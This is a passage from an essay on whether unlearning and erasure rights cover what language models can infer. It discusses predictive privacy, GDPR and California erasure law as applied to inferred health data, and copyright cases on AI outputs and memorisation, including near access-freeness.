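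Mühlhoff leaves open whether a prediction that nobody acts on is also a violation. His broader description of the concept in *The Predictive Privacy Project* requires only that someone predict sensitive information about a person without her knowledge and against her will. If a curious neighbour asks a chatbot about Maria's health and does nothing with the answer, only the broader version clearly counts this as a violation. That version seems closer to how people think about medical secrets, since most patients would object to a neighbour reading their medical notes even if nothing came of it. But it also covers a friend who reads about diabetes and silently guesses that Maria is ill, which few people would call a violation. Restricting the broader version to companies and the systems they run would exclude the friend, but the restriction would need to be justified.

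The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Bun and colleagues defend the Census Bureau, which publishes patterns, while Mühlhoff criticises companies that apply patterns to customers. One can consistently say that the cancer study wronged nobody and that an insurer wrongs a smoker by secretly using it. Kifer and colleagues call the inference about the smoker unwanted, but say that it isn't a breach by the people who hold the data. Maria can accept this and still object to what the user and the model did.

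Deletion is a poor remedy for her objection, for reasons that *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) gives in a discussion of consent. The American retailer Target wanted to know which of its customers were pregnant. A few had told the company by using its baby shower registry, so analysts looked for distinctive patterns in what those women bought, then searched everyone else's purchases for the same patterns. Target could then infer pregnancies that customers had never disclosed to it. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority, because the few people who disclose something make the choice for everyone who resembles them.

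The more representative the consenting group is, the less it matters whether anyone else consents. The same must be true of deletion. Removing one patient from thousands barely changes what a model can predict about diabetes. Removing a hundred also changes little, unless they share something that the remaining patients lack. Anonymizing records protects people no better than requiring consent, because a company can learn the pattern from anonymous records and then apply it to a customer whose name it knows.

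### What changes when anyone can make the inference

Inferences like these predate language models. Mühlhoff mentions a 2013 study that predicted people's sexual orientation from their Facebook data, and one from 2019 that predicted conditions including diabetes and depression from their posts. But a user of a language model needs only a question and some facts about the person, whereas Target needed analysts and years of purchase records.

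Greater accuracy doesn't refute the smoking argument. If scientists did nothing wrong by finding a weak link between smoking and cancer, they would have done nothing wrong by finding a strong one. But the example is persuasive partly because the link is weak. Someone who learns that Mr S has a raised risk still doesn't know whether he has cancer. As predictions improve, hearing one becomes nearly equivalent to reading the person's medical notes, and it makes little difference to that person that the information came from strangers' data.

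A high accuracy figure can make a prediction seem closer to that point than it is. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have diabetes, and a model correctly classifies 90 percent of them and 90 percent of the others. It will flag 90 people who have the disease and 90 who don't, so half of those it flags are healthy. A second model that is right for 99 percent of each group will flag 99 people who have the disease and 9 who don't, so a flagged person has a 92 percent chance of having it. Mühlhoff's definition covers both models, but a rule against revealing accurate facts would miss most of the harm done by the first, which wrongly labels many healthy people as diabetic.

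Easy inference also weakens the smoking argument. Under that argument, the researchers who discover a pattern do nothing wrong, but the insurer who later uses it on a customer might. A developer whose model learns from patients' records and then answers a stranger's question about Maria has both discovered the pattern and used it on someone, so it can't defend the answer by saying that learning about diabetes was legitimate. The user who chose to ask about her shares the responsibility, but the developer decides whether its model answers such questions about identifiable people.

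This suggests different remedies for different inferences. Where an inference depends on the records of a few identifiable people, as with a sibling's genome, removing those records can prevent it. But doing so lets one person's wish for privacy override another's choice to contribute, so the developer would need a better reason than the request alone. If the inference depends on the records of thousands of strangers, removal would have to destroy the pattern itself, and the model could then no longer help a patient understand her own symptoms. The developer can instead keep the pattern and filter out the model's guesses about private individuals' illnesses.

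## What data-protection law requires for inferred personal data

Neither European nor Californian law has a general rule that an organisation erasing a fact must also erase whatever would let others infer it. Whether an item must be erased depends on factors such as whether it counts as information about the person, who holds it, and whether the holder has a lawful reason to keep it. Maria's erasure requests may therefore have different outcomes for her hospital notes, the pharmacy letter, an insurer's note that she is "probably diabetic", and a model that could produce the same inference.

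### What Article 17 covers

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require an organisation to erase "personal data concerning him or her" if one of six grounds applies. Four could help Maria: the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose, she has withdrawn the consent it relied on, she objects and it has no overriding reason to continue, or it processed the data unlawfully. The organisation can still refuse if it needs the data for freedom of expression, a legal duty or public task, public health, legal claims, or research that erasure would seriously impair.

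Article 17 covers personal data "concerning" a person, which includes what an organisation has worked out about them. The GDPR right to take one's data to a rival service is narrower and covers only data that the person provided. In their 2018 guidelines on profiling, the EU's data-protection authorities confirmed that people can seek erasure of both the data that went into a profile and the resulting profile or score. Maria can therefore ask the insurer to delete its note even though she never told it anything about her health. The note doesn't have to be a proven fact, because the EU Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017), a case about an exam script, that opinions and assessments of a person can be personal data.

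Article 17 doesn't mention the other information from which someone could reach the same conclusion. Maria can ask for the pharmacy letter to be erased because it concerns her, but she needs a ground, as she would for any other data. She can't ask the same for the medical pages about metformin, which concern nobody in particular, or for other patients' records. She can therefore have only one of the two facts behind the deduction removed. Removing it is enough to prevent this particular deduction if the developer recognises the letter as hers and no other document repeats what it says.

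### Hiding the link and leaving the source

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices of a property auction to recover Mario Costeja González's social-security debts. More than ten years later, a Google search for his name still led to them. Spain's data-protection authority rejected his complaint against the newspaper, which had printed the notices on a ministry's orders, but upheld the one against Google. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine may have to remove links from the results for a person's name even if the page is lawful and stays online. Readers could still find the notices in the newspaper's archive or by searching for other words.

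*Google v CNIL* (2019) also allowed information to remain findable, in this case through non-EU versions of Google's search engine. The French authority had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove links from every version worldwide. The Court held that EU law doesn't require worldwide removal, although it doesn't forbid national authorities from ordering it. Google had to remove the links from the versions for all EU countries and, where necessary, prevent or at least "seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching them through a search for the name. Making the information impossible for anyone to find would have required much more in both cases.

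Bogen and colleagues say that output suppression is the technique closest to this version of the right to be forgotten. A filter that stops a chatbot from answering questions about Maria's health would do for her roughly what Google had to do for Costeja.

But *Google Spain* is less helpful to developers than the comparison suggests. The newspaper and the search engine were separate organisations, and the newspaper had its own legal reason to keep the notices online. A developer that holds Maria's hospital notes and also runs the chatbot is in both positions, so it needs its own justification for keeping the notes. The Court was also concerned that searching for a name produces a structured overview of a person's life from information that people could otherwise have connected only with great difficulty, if at all. A model that combines the pharmacy letter with a medical page goes further,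 because it can give an answer that appears on no page.

### When a clue counts as sensitive data

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids organisations to process data revealing certain things about a person, including health, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. The rule would protect people much less if it covered only data that state these things outright.

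The Court addressed this in case C-184/20 (2022). Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including the name of any spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published much of this online. One director refused to file a declaration. The form didn't ask about sexual orientation, but readers could often infer it from the couple's names. The Court held that publishing data that could indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. It also held that publishing partners' names online went further than strictly necessary to fight corruption.

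Later rulings have followed the same approach. *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) concerned records of Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps. The Court held that such data can be sensitive whether or not what they reveal is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to learn it.

*Lindenapotheke* (2024) is the case closest to Maria's pharmacy letter. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines through Amazon. The Court held that the orders were health data because someone could infer a named customer's health from the medicine's uses. It considered a probable inference sufficient, even though customers might have been buying for somebody else. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, had recommended the opposite because he thought such inferences too speculative.

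Under the Court's reasoning, a letter stating that Maria takes metformin is health data, even though doctors also prescribe the drug for other conditions. If the developer trained on the letter without her explicit consent or another Article 9 exception, it processed the letter unlawfully, which is a ground for erasure. EU law can therefore require the developer to erase the letter, even though Wu and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning would let the developer keep it because the inference is only probable. Because the letter is itself protected, Maria doesn't have to show that it could be used to infer some other forgotten fact.

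These rulings don't create a duty to remove everything from which personal data could be inferred. C-184/20 was about publication, and the Court did not order anyone to delete partners' names from other sources. In all three cases, the inference also started with information about the person concerned, such as a partner's name or a purchase, rather than only with strangers' records.

It is also unclear how strongly data must suggest a sensitive trait for Article 9 to apply, because the Court set no minimum probability. A surname can suggest someone's ethnic origin and a lunch order their religion, so if every hint counted, Article 9 would cover a great deal of ordinary data. The pharmacy letter surely qualifies and Maria's postcode presumably doesn't, but the rulings don't settle the cases in between.

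### The proposal to redefine personal data

In November 2025, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data, on which all these rights depend. White (2026) explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data would not necessarily have been personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. A report by the think tank CERRE, *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), describes the proposal as entity-specific, meaning that the same record could be personal data for one organisation but not for another.

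Suppose the hospital replaces Maria's name with a code and gives her notes, but not the key, to a developer. Under the proposal, the developer might have been able to treat the notes as outside the GDPR and ignore a request to erase them. A user who knew Maria's age, town and symptoms might still connect the notes with her.

The Court had already moved some way in this direction when it held in *EDPS v SRB* (2025) that data with the names replaced by codes are not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives them. According to White, European Data Protection Supervisor Wojciech Wiewiórowski still warned that the Commission's wording would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

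The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on 21 October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the Council's position would also let companies train AI on personal data without pseudonymising it if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so, though people could still object. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. In June 2026, CERRE had already described the new definition as rejected, but the negotiations could still revive it. The existing definition remains in force in the meantime.

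The package also covers sensitive data that end up in a model by accident. The Commission proposed that developers should try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data from appearing in outputs. CERRE calls this approach "avoid–remove–protect". It would let developers lawfully suppress the data instead of removing them in those cases, and after *Lindenapotheke* it would presumably cover the pharmacy letter as well as the hospital notes.

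### Finding one person in a model

A developer can erase Maria's notes from its training data without changing the trained model. Whether she also has rights over the model depends on whether it contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. Later that year the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, stated instead that personal data "may still remain 'absorbed' in the parameters of the model" (quoted in Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026, *Models in the dark*).

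The European Data Protection Board would treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could get personal data from it about people in its training data, whether by extracting the data deliberately or by coming across them in an ordinary answer. The test protects only people whose data the developer used for training. A model that never trained on anything about Maria could guess her illness from her symptoms and still pass.

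According to the CNIL, a developer might check whether a model has retained someone's data by searching the training data, if it still has them, and then questioning the model with carefully chosen prompts. The person can help by supplying prompts that she thinks reveal her data. The CNIL warns, however, that the model's answer may come from correlations it learned from other data. The chatbot may also have found the information through a web search, in which case the model itself may contain nothing about her.

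If the chatbot says that Maria has diabetes, she can't tell which of these has happened. A developer could turn off web search and ask about several invented women who share Maria's age, postcode and symptoms. If the chatbot gives them all the same diagnosis, it is probably applying a general pattern. If it gives the diagnosis only for Maria, it has probably memorised something about her or deduced the diagnosis from a document such as the pharmacy letter. The test doesn't distinguish memorisation from deduction, but either would be a reason to look for her documents in the training data.

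Article 11 of the GDPR may let a developer avoid this work. Under it, an organisation that no longer needs to know who its data are about doesn't have to keep extra information just to identify people. If it can show that it can't identify someone, it can generally decline her request unless she provides details that let it do so. The CNIL accepts that developers may be able to make this argument about a model. Graßhoff and colleagues warn that a broad reading of the article could become a "dangerous loophole".

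Their shortened quotation from the CNIL makes the loophole look wider than it is. It suggests that a developer generally can't identify a particular person in a model. In full, the CNIL says that a developer generally can't identify all the memorised data about a particular person without further information. The CNIL adds that tests can sometimes show whether a model has learned something about someone, and that its position holds only for the current state of the art. A developer that refused Maria's request without trying any prompts would go well beyond that guidance.

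### Whether cost can justify a refusal

The CNIL regards retraining as the most effective response once a developer has found someone's data in a model. The developer can handle several requests in one retraining, but it has to respond to each within a month, or within three months if the request is complex. Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL's fallback is robust output filters.

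To decide what is proportionate, the CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost to the developer. In one of its two examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a large language model that would be very expensive to retrain, and the developer may in principle refuse. In the other, a claimant discovers that a model trained on real claims to help insurance companies reveals the financial settlement of his claim. Here the developer must in principle offer a solution, even though the claimant hadn't objected to the use of his data in training. Maria resembles the claimant in that her data are sensitive and she isn't a public figure, but the model may be just as expensive to retrain as the one in the first example.

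Some lawyers reject the cost argument. Graßhoff and colleagues cite Juliussen and co-workers, who maintain that Article 17 gives people a legal basis to demand full retraining because no other method has a proven guarantee. Article 17 has no general exception for cost. The CNIL bases its position on treating erasure mainly as a consequence of the right to object, which lets an organisation put forward compelling reasons of its own. That reasoning is weaker if Maria has withdrawn her consent or the developer never had a lawful basis for using her health data, because those grounds for erasure don't depend on an objection.

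CERRE, whose project had support from companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, sees a "structural mismatch" between the right to erasure and the way models distribute what they learn. It argues that developers should design models with erasure in mind rather than treat it as a repair. Better design could make Maria's notes easier to remove, but it would do little about a guess based on other patients' records, which a model could still make even after the full retraining that Juliussen and co-workers want.

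### California's right to know and right to delete

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) explicitly counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to create a profile of a consumer's characteristics, preferences, behaviour or abilities. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to know about these inferences whether the business made them itself or obtained them elsewhere. The opinion gives the example of a business that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code, uses it only to deliver a parcel and then discards it. That business doesn't have to disclose the inference because it hasn't built a profile.

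The right to delete is narrower, because section 1798.105 covers only personal information that a business has collected "from the consumer". If Target profiles a Californian customer as pregnant, she can ask to see that inference and can generally ask the company to delete the purchase records behind it. But the section's wording doesn't give her a right to have the inference deleted, because she didn't supply it, so the company may keep it after deleting the records.

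*Forget Me Not?* (2026), a law-review article on unlearning by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, describes section 1798.105 as covering information "collected by businesses". This omits the restriction that the information must have been collected from the consumer. Bogen and colleagues report that California's regulators let people exercise their rights over inferences in profiles. That is true of the right to know, but too broad if it includes the general right to delete.

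The separate Delete Act goes further for data brokers, which sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. People can send a single request to all registered brokers through a state website, and since August 2026 the brokers have had to act on them. With some exceptions, brokers must delete all personal information related to the person making the request, whether or not that person provided it. Because the CCPA's definition of personal information includes inferences in profiles, a broker that has labelled Maria "likely diabetic" would generally have to delete the label.

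California has also amended the CCPA to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. A developer there can't simply argue, as the Hamburg authority did, that a model contains only numbers. But the amendment didn't extend the right to delete, which covers only information the business collected from the consumer. Even if a model's guess about Maria's health counts as personal information, the developer didn't collect it from her. The CCPA also exempts much of the medical information that other health-privacy laws cover, so it may not cover her hospital notes.

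### Two views of what remains after retraining

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether removing a person's data satisfies her rights if the model can still infer things about her. Bogen and colleagues think deletion may be enough if her complaint is that she never consented to the use of her data. They say the remaining inferences may not matter as long as they come from training data and prompts "processed with proper consent".

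That condition excludes the deduction from the pharmacy letter if Maria never agreed to its use, and a guess based on symptoms that her employer typed in without asking her. The condition clearly holds if Maria describes her own symptoms to a model trained on records from patients who agreed, but in that case she is requesting the inference herself. On this view, people can object to many inferences that the retraining standard would allow.

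Hutson and colleagues take a stricter view, arguing that even a model statistically indistinguishable from one trained without a person's data may contain patterns that still shape its outputs about that person. They think this undermines privacy law's aims of giving people control over their information and protecting them from damage to their reputations. They question whether a developer has erased someone's personal information if the model can still regenerate it.

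Later in the article, however, they say that a model functionally equivalent to one trained without her data would satisfy both the letter and the spirit of the right to erasure. It is hard to hold both positions, because if a model is indistinguishable from the retrained one, any remaining pattern that points to her must be available from other data, so it can't be evidence that her own data still influence the model.

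Their argument is much stronger against unlearning that only approximates retraining, where traces of her data may well survive. They also describe attacks that compare a model's answers before and after a deletion to detect whether someone's data were in the original training set. These can sometimes be more reliable than attacks on the original model alone. They could work even after perfect retraining if both versions are available, so developers have a good reason to withdraw old versions. But the attacks don't show that an inference from strangers' records violates the right to erasure.

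The appeal to control could still apply to such inferences, since Maria has little control over her reputation if a chatbot tells people she is ill. But a right for people to control every description of themselves would also cover unwelcome newspaper articles, and Article 17 makes an exception for freedom of expression. Maria's case is strong because she is a private individual and the description concerns her health. Those reasons apply wherever the model got its information.

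Residual influence can also matter when nobody's information is at risk of exposure. Hutson and colleagues discuss Everalbum, an American company that used customers' photographs to develop facial recognition. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to delete photographs it had kept unlawfully, along with the models and algorithms it had built with them. Otherwise the company could have kept profiting from a product those photographs had improved. Preventing that requires removing the skills a model learned from the photographs, even if the model could never identify a customer.

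### A recorded guess and an ability to guess

Bogen and colleagues distinguish a stored inference from a model's ability to make one. They say that if a system has generated and saved a statement about a person's health, that person may reasonably expect it to be deleted. Suppression may be more appropriate if the model could produce the statement only by combining general patterns with details in a prompt.

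Suppose an insurer's employee enters Maria's age and symptoms into a chatbot, which replies that she probably has diabetes. The reply is information about an identifiable person, so it is personal data even if it is wrong. The chatbot company may save it in a conversation log, and the employee may copy it into Maria's file. Under the GDPR, she can ask each company to erase its copy. If the insurer has shared the guess with others, Article 19 requires it to tell them about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

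The timing of deletion also matters because some companies reuse prompts and outputs for further training, as Graßhoff and colleagues note. If the chatbot company trains its next model on the saved conversation, that model may learn the sentence "Maria probably has diabetes" and repeat it to someone who has never mentioned her symptoms. The inference would then be memorised data, and removing it may require retraining, which is much more expensive than deleting the log before the training run.

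Before anyone types in Maria's details, a model that is able to guess things about her may contain no information about her, in which case there is nothing to erase under Article 17. A right to delete that ability would also give her power over what the model learned from other patients. But when someone uses the model to guess something about her, that person or the company running the model is processing information about her, and data-protection law can apply.

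It is less clear whether the user or the provider is responsible. An earlier version of the CNIL's guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), made the user responsible when an output came from a statistical inference about personal data in the prompt, and the provider responsible only for what came from the model's "memory". The CNIL left that passage out of its January 2026 version.

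The 2024 rule would have worked reasonably well for the insurer, which has duties under the GDPR and could face a complaint. It would have worked badly for a curious neighbour, because the GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal or household activities, so the rule would have left nobody responsible for the guess. The GDPR's preamble states that the regulation still applies to companies that provide the means for such personal processing, so the neighbour's exemption doesn't automatically extend to the chatbot company. Maria could ask that company to erase its log of the conversation, but only a filter would stop the model from making the same guess for the next neighbour who asks.

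## Whether copyright covers anything that can be inferred from a work

Data-protection law covers Maria's diagnosis however anyone phrases it, but copyright covers how an author expresses information, not the information itself. A newspaper that asks a developer to make a model forget its article about an earthquake can object if the model reproduces the article's sentences. It has no copyright claim if the model gives the earthquake's magnitude and death toll in other words, even if the newspaper's own reporter discovered them first.

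In the United States this rule comes from section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which denies protection to ideas, procedures, methods of operation and discoveries. The Ninth Circuit's *Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states, also applies it to facts, such as the names and addresses in a telephone directory. Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, gives the example of a cookbook, where copyright may cover the text and photographs but not the method of cooking a dish. For the same reason, the publisher of Lena's memoir can ask a developer to remove her wording but has no claim over method H.

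To win an infringement case in the US, a plaintiff must show that the defendant copied the work and that the result is substantially similar to its protected parts. Judge Sidney Stein is hearing a large group of cases against OpenAI in New York. According to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* (2025), he had already decided in one of them that summaries of news articles were not substantially similar to the articles. So copyright gives a news publisher no basis for asking that the facts it reported become impossible to infer.

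### Facts that an author made up

The rule that copyright does not cover facts is harder to apply to fiction, because the author invented the facts. In the 1990s a publisher brought out a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*, such as which candy the character Kramer eats while watching an operation. In *Castle Rock Entertainment, Inc. v. Carol Publishing Group, Inc.*, Walker (1998) ruled for the federal appeals court in New York that the book infringed copyright. Anyone may repeat true facts about the programme, such as the actors' names and the number of days it takes to shoot an episode. But the programme's writers invented Kramer's enjoyment of watching airport baggage carousels, so the court treated that detail as creative expression.

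The publisher lost even though nobody could have reconstructed an episode from the quiz. In an earlier case about photographs of a ballet, the same court had held that the test is whether the copy is substantially similar to the original, not whether anyone could recreate the original from it. So copyright is quite unlike the non-derivability standard. A developer could make it impossible to recover a single scene of a novel from a model and still face a claim over the invented details the model repeats.

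The amount of copying matters too. Walker treated the whole series as one work and found that copying 643 fragments of it was plainly more than trivial. The publisher would have had a better defence if it had taken a few fragments from each of 84 unrelated programmes. A chatbot that tells one user what Kramer was eating has presumably copied too little to infringe. If it can answer all 643 questions, it can supply as much of *Seinfeld* as the book did, but perhaps no single user asks more than three. The ruling doesn't settle whether a court should add up the answers given to different users. Maria's case has no such minimum, because a single word can reveal her diagnosis.

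Ten years later, in *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. et al v. RDR Books et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York applied the same reasoning to a reference book. The Harry Potter Lexicon, an alphabetical guide with 2,437 entries, drew about 450 manuscript pages of material from J.K. Rowling's novels and two short companion books. Its publisher argued that the Lexicon used invented facts to inform readers rather than entertain them, and presented them in a different order from the story. The judge held that neither the purpose nor the order made the Lexicon less similar to the novels, since expression doesn't become fact when it is rearranged.

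The judge considered the publisher's purpose under fair use, a US defence that permits some copying after weighing its purpose, the kind of work copied, the amount taken and the effect on the market. A guide that helps readers look things up serves a different purpose from a novel, which counted in the Lexicon's favour. But the Lexicon copied much of Rowling's language, including her description of an old witch whose lined face looked draped in cobwebs, and most of the content of the companion books, and the defence failed. According to Stanford CIS (2008), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, the judge suggested that the publisher might have had a stronger argument had it given only the "bare fictional facts" without retelling parts of the story. The judge also held that Rowling had no exclusive right to the market for Harry Potter encyclopedias.

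This leaves a language model more room than the *Seinfeld* case suggests. A model that briefly explains what a boggart is does roughly what the judge thought a reference book might lawfully do. Its output is harder to defend if it narrates Harry's seven years at school or explains the boggart using Rowling's similes.

### Plot summaries and sequels

In October 2025 Stein refused to dismiss novelists' claim against OpenAI over what ChatGPT writes about their books. He relied on outputs about George R. R. Martin's work, including a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. Stein wrote that the summary conveyed the feel of the original by "parroting the plot, characters, and themes" (quoted in IPWatchdog). *Is Winter Coming for OpenAI?*, a post on the AI-lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, quotes his conclusion that a reasonable jury could find the summary substantially similar because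 it incorporated the setting, plot and characters. In a footnote he distinguished the *Game of Thrones* summary from the news summaries.

By Stein's reasoning, a model that retells a deleted novel's story from reviews and study guides could infringe copyright if the retelling is detailed enough. So for fiction, copyright may protect what a model can infer from the retained data.

Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that Stein also relied on ChatGPT's outline for an alternative sequel. This example is more striking because such an outline is meant to describe events that Martin never wrote. ChatGPT inferred what might happen next from his characters and setting. Authors have exclusive rights over derivative works, which include translations, dramatisations and, as courts generally understand it, sequels. An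 inference that appears nowhere in the training data can therefore infringe if it reuses enough of what the author created.

Law professor Matthew Sag, in *Copyright Winter is Coming (to Wikipedia?)*, objects that the ruling makes short summaries of popular fiction very likely to infringe unless they qualify as fair use. He considers this an assault on the distinction between ideas and expression that affects thousands of Wikipedia entries. Techdirt's *Book Reports Potentially Copyright Infringing, Thanks To Court Attacks On LLMs* jokes that schoolchildren now have an excuse not to write book reports.

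His worry is reasonable, but the ruling was narrower. Stein held only that a jury could find for the authors, not that it should, and he left fair use for later. Courts in older cases also distinguished between levels of detail. A guidebook to the series *Twin Peaks* infringed copyright by recounting eight episodes over 46 pages, with every twist in order. The Lexicon judge contrasted this with the Lexicon's skeletal plot outlines, which he didn't regard as an unauthorised abridgement, although they still helped to show substantial similarity. In a 1930 case about a stage play, Judge Learned Hand explained why there is no precise rule. One can describe any story in more and more general terms until only an idea is left, such as "a boy learns that he is a wizard", and Hand thought nobody would ever be able to fix the point at which this happens.

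Later developments haven't resolved the matter. Sookman reports in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* that in December 2025 Stein again let claims over AI outputs go forward, this time from a media company. On 4 September 2026 the Authors Guild (2026) and other plaintiffs asked him to decide their case without a trial. Hendrix (2026) says in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the key issue is whether training on copyrighted material is fair use. OpenAI and Microsoft say that models learn from works without reproducing them, while publishers say that the companies made unlicensed copies to build competing products. In November 2026 Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders but had not yet ruled.

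A ruling that training is fair use wouldn't necessarily protect the outputs. Bogen and colleagues think courts are less likely to excuse an output that is substantially similar to a work, unless the output parodies or comments on the work. They also point out that nobody can program a general test for substantial similarity, since copying a colour scheme may matter for one picture and not for another. A developer therefore has no formula for blocking unlawful summaries while allowing lawful ones.

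### Whether the model is itself a copy

Besides objecting to what a model writes, a publisher may claim that the model itself contains the publisher's novel, even if no one ever extracts the text. Bogen and colleagues leave that question aside, but two European courts addressed it within a week of each other in November 2025.

In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the photo agency Getty argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the UK by making its image generator, Stable Diffusion, available there. The High Court in London held that a model that doesn't store or reproduce the photographs isn't an infringing copy, even if its developer trained it on them. *GEMA v OpenAI* concerned the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. A regional court in Munich held that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters and that this was a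 reproduction under copyright law. It also held that the European exception for text and data mining, which permits copying in order to analyse works, didn't cover lasting memorisation of the lyrics.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Getty's case didn't depend on showing that the model had memorised particular photographs, whereas GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, could point to whole memorised verses. But the courts do disagree on whether numbers that let a system regenerate a work count as a copy of it. Both were courts of first instance, and the London judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

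If memorised text in the parameters is a copy, a filter only hides the infringement, and the publisher is entitled to have the text removed. On the London court's view, blocking the output may be enough. Getty had dropped its separate claim over Stable Diffusion's outputs after Stability blocked the prompts in question.

The Munich court also had to decide how the lyrics had come to appear in the outputs, and it reasoned that they were too long and complex for coincidence. That reasoning is sound for nearly all creative text, and it makes copyright easier to police than privacy in one respect. Although a chatbot that correctly names Maria's illness may have inferred it, one that recites three verses of a song can't have deduced them from a description of the song. It must have got the words from its training or from a source supplied to it later.

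### Mickey Mouse without Disney's pictures

A model can learn to depict a copyrighted character without training on the copyright owner's own files. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse under certain conditions. Its training data contain no unlicensed copies of Disney's in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they do include people's own photographs of him, for example from trips to Disney World. Bogen and colleagues show that when a user types "Mickey Mouse", CommonCanvas can produce a picture that a court might well find substantially similar to the character.

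CommonCanvas never trained on Disney's unlicensed images, so by the retraining standard it already fully satisfies a request to forget them. If Disney sued over the output, the developer might argue that those images can't have caused the resemblance. US law allows independent creation. The Supreme Court gives the example of two poets who have never heard of each other but write identical poems, and each may claim copyright in their own.

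Somebody at Disney drew Mickey, somebody else made a costume from the drawings, a visitor photographed the costume, and CommonCanvas learned from the photograph. The resemblance in its output therefore traces back to Disney, so CommonCanvas is not in the position of either poet. The visitor can license her photograph, but she can't give away Disney's rights in the character it shows. Even a lawful derivative work can pass on the character. Bogen and colleagues call the argument from a retrained model tempting but incorrect, because other copies or derivative works may remain in the data and still influence what the model draws.

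The opposite argument is better. An artist might show that a model retrained without her work no longer produces the disputed picture, and conclude that her work was the cause. This argument is also imperfect, because training is partly random and one changed output proves little. She would need to compare many outputs from several models, and somebody would still have to judge which differences matter in copyright.

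A developer could test for independent creation by removing every photograph of a Mickey costume, toy or balloon from the training data and retraining the model. If the new model still drew him when asked for a cheerful cartoon mouse, coincidence would be a more credible explanation, though the developer might also have to remove written descriptions of him. To be certain of preventing the resemblance, the developer might have to remove other cartoon mice too, even though Disney has no claim to them. The developer would also need to check dates, because the earliest version of Mickey, from 1928, has been out of copyright in the US since 2024 and later versions haven't.

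### Near access-freeness

In *Castle Rock* the author of the quiz admitted copying from *Seinfeld*, so the judges had only to assess similarity. A developer with millions of works in its data would like to know in advance that a model is unlikely to copy any of them. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proposed a definition called near access-freeness that combines the two legal requirements, access and similarity. For each copyrighted work C, it compares the developer's model with a "safe" model that had no access to C. The developer's model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every possible output y,

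p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x)

where p(y | x) is the probability that the developer's model responds to x with y, and safe_C(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. The number k, measured in bits, limits how much more likely access to the work can make any output.

Suppose a safe model, which was not trained on a novel, would write something very close to the novel's first page about once in a trillion attempts. If k is 10, the developer's model can be at most 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely to do so, which is about once in a billion attempts. If a user pastes in the page and asks the safe model to repeat it, it will, so the definition permits the developer's model to do the same. Vyas and colleagues compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where nobody would blame the software.

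The safe model can be one retrained without C, but training one for every work would be too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead propose splitting the data in two, so that each work is in only one half, and training a model on each half. The simplest way to combine the two models is to give each possible output the lower of their probabilities, then scale these up so that they add to one. If one model has memorised a poem and would produce it 90 percent of the time, but the other would produce it once in a trillion attempts, the poem's probability before scaling is one in a trillion. In an experiment, the researchers added many copies of two pictures to a set of small images. A model trained on all the images reproduced both pictures, and each model trained on one half reproduced the picture in that half. The combined model was designed to be very unlikely to reproduce either. The method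 works only if the developer can keep all copies of a work in the same half, which is hard for a novel that hundreds of websites quote.

Near access-freeness is deliberately weaker than differential privacy. It limits what a model produces but not what its parameters contain, so a model that had memorised its entire training set could still qualify if its outputs didn't reproduce that material. The Munich court would presumably regard such a model as containing copies of the works it had memorised. Vyas and colleagues also note that copying a few bits of information from a book is unlikely to infringe copyright, even though revealing a few bits about a person can seriously breach their privacy.

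### Influence that copyright allows

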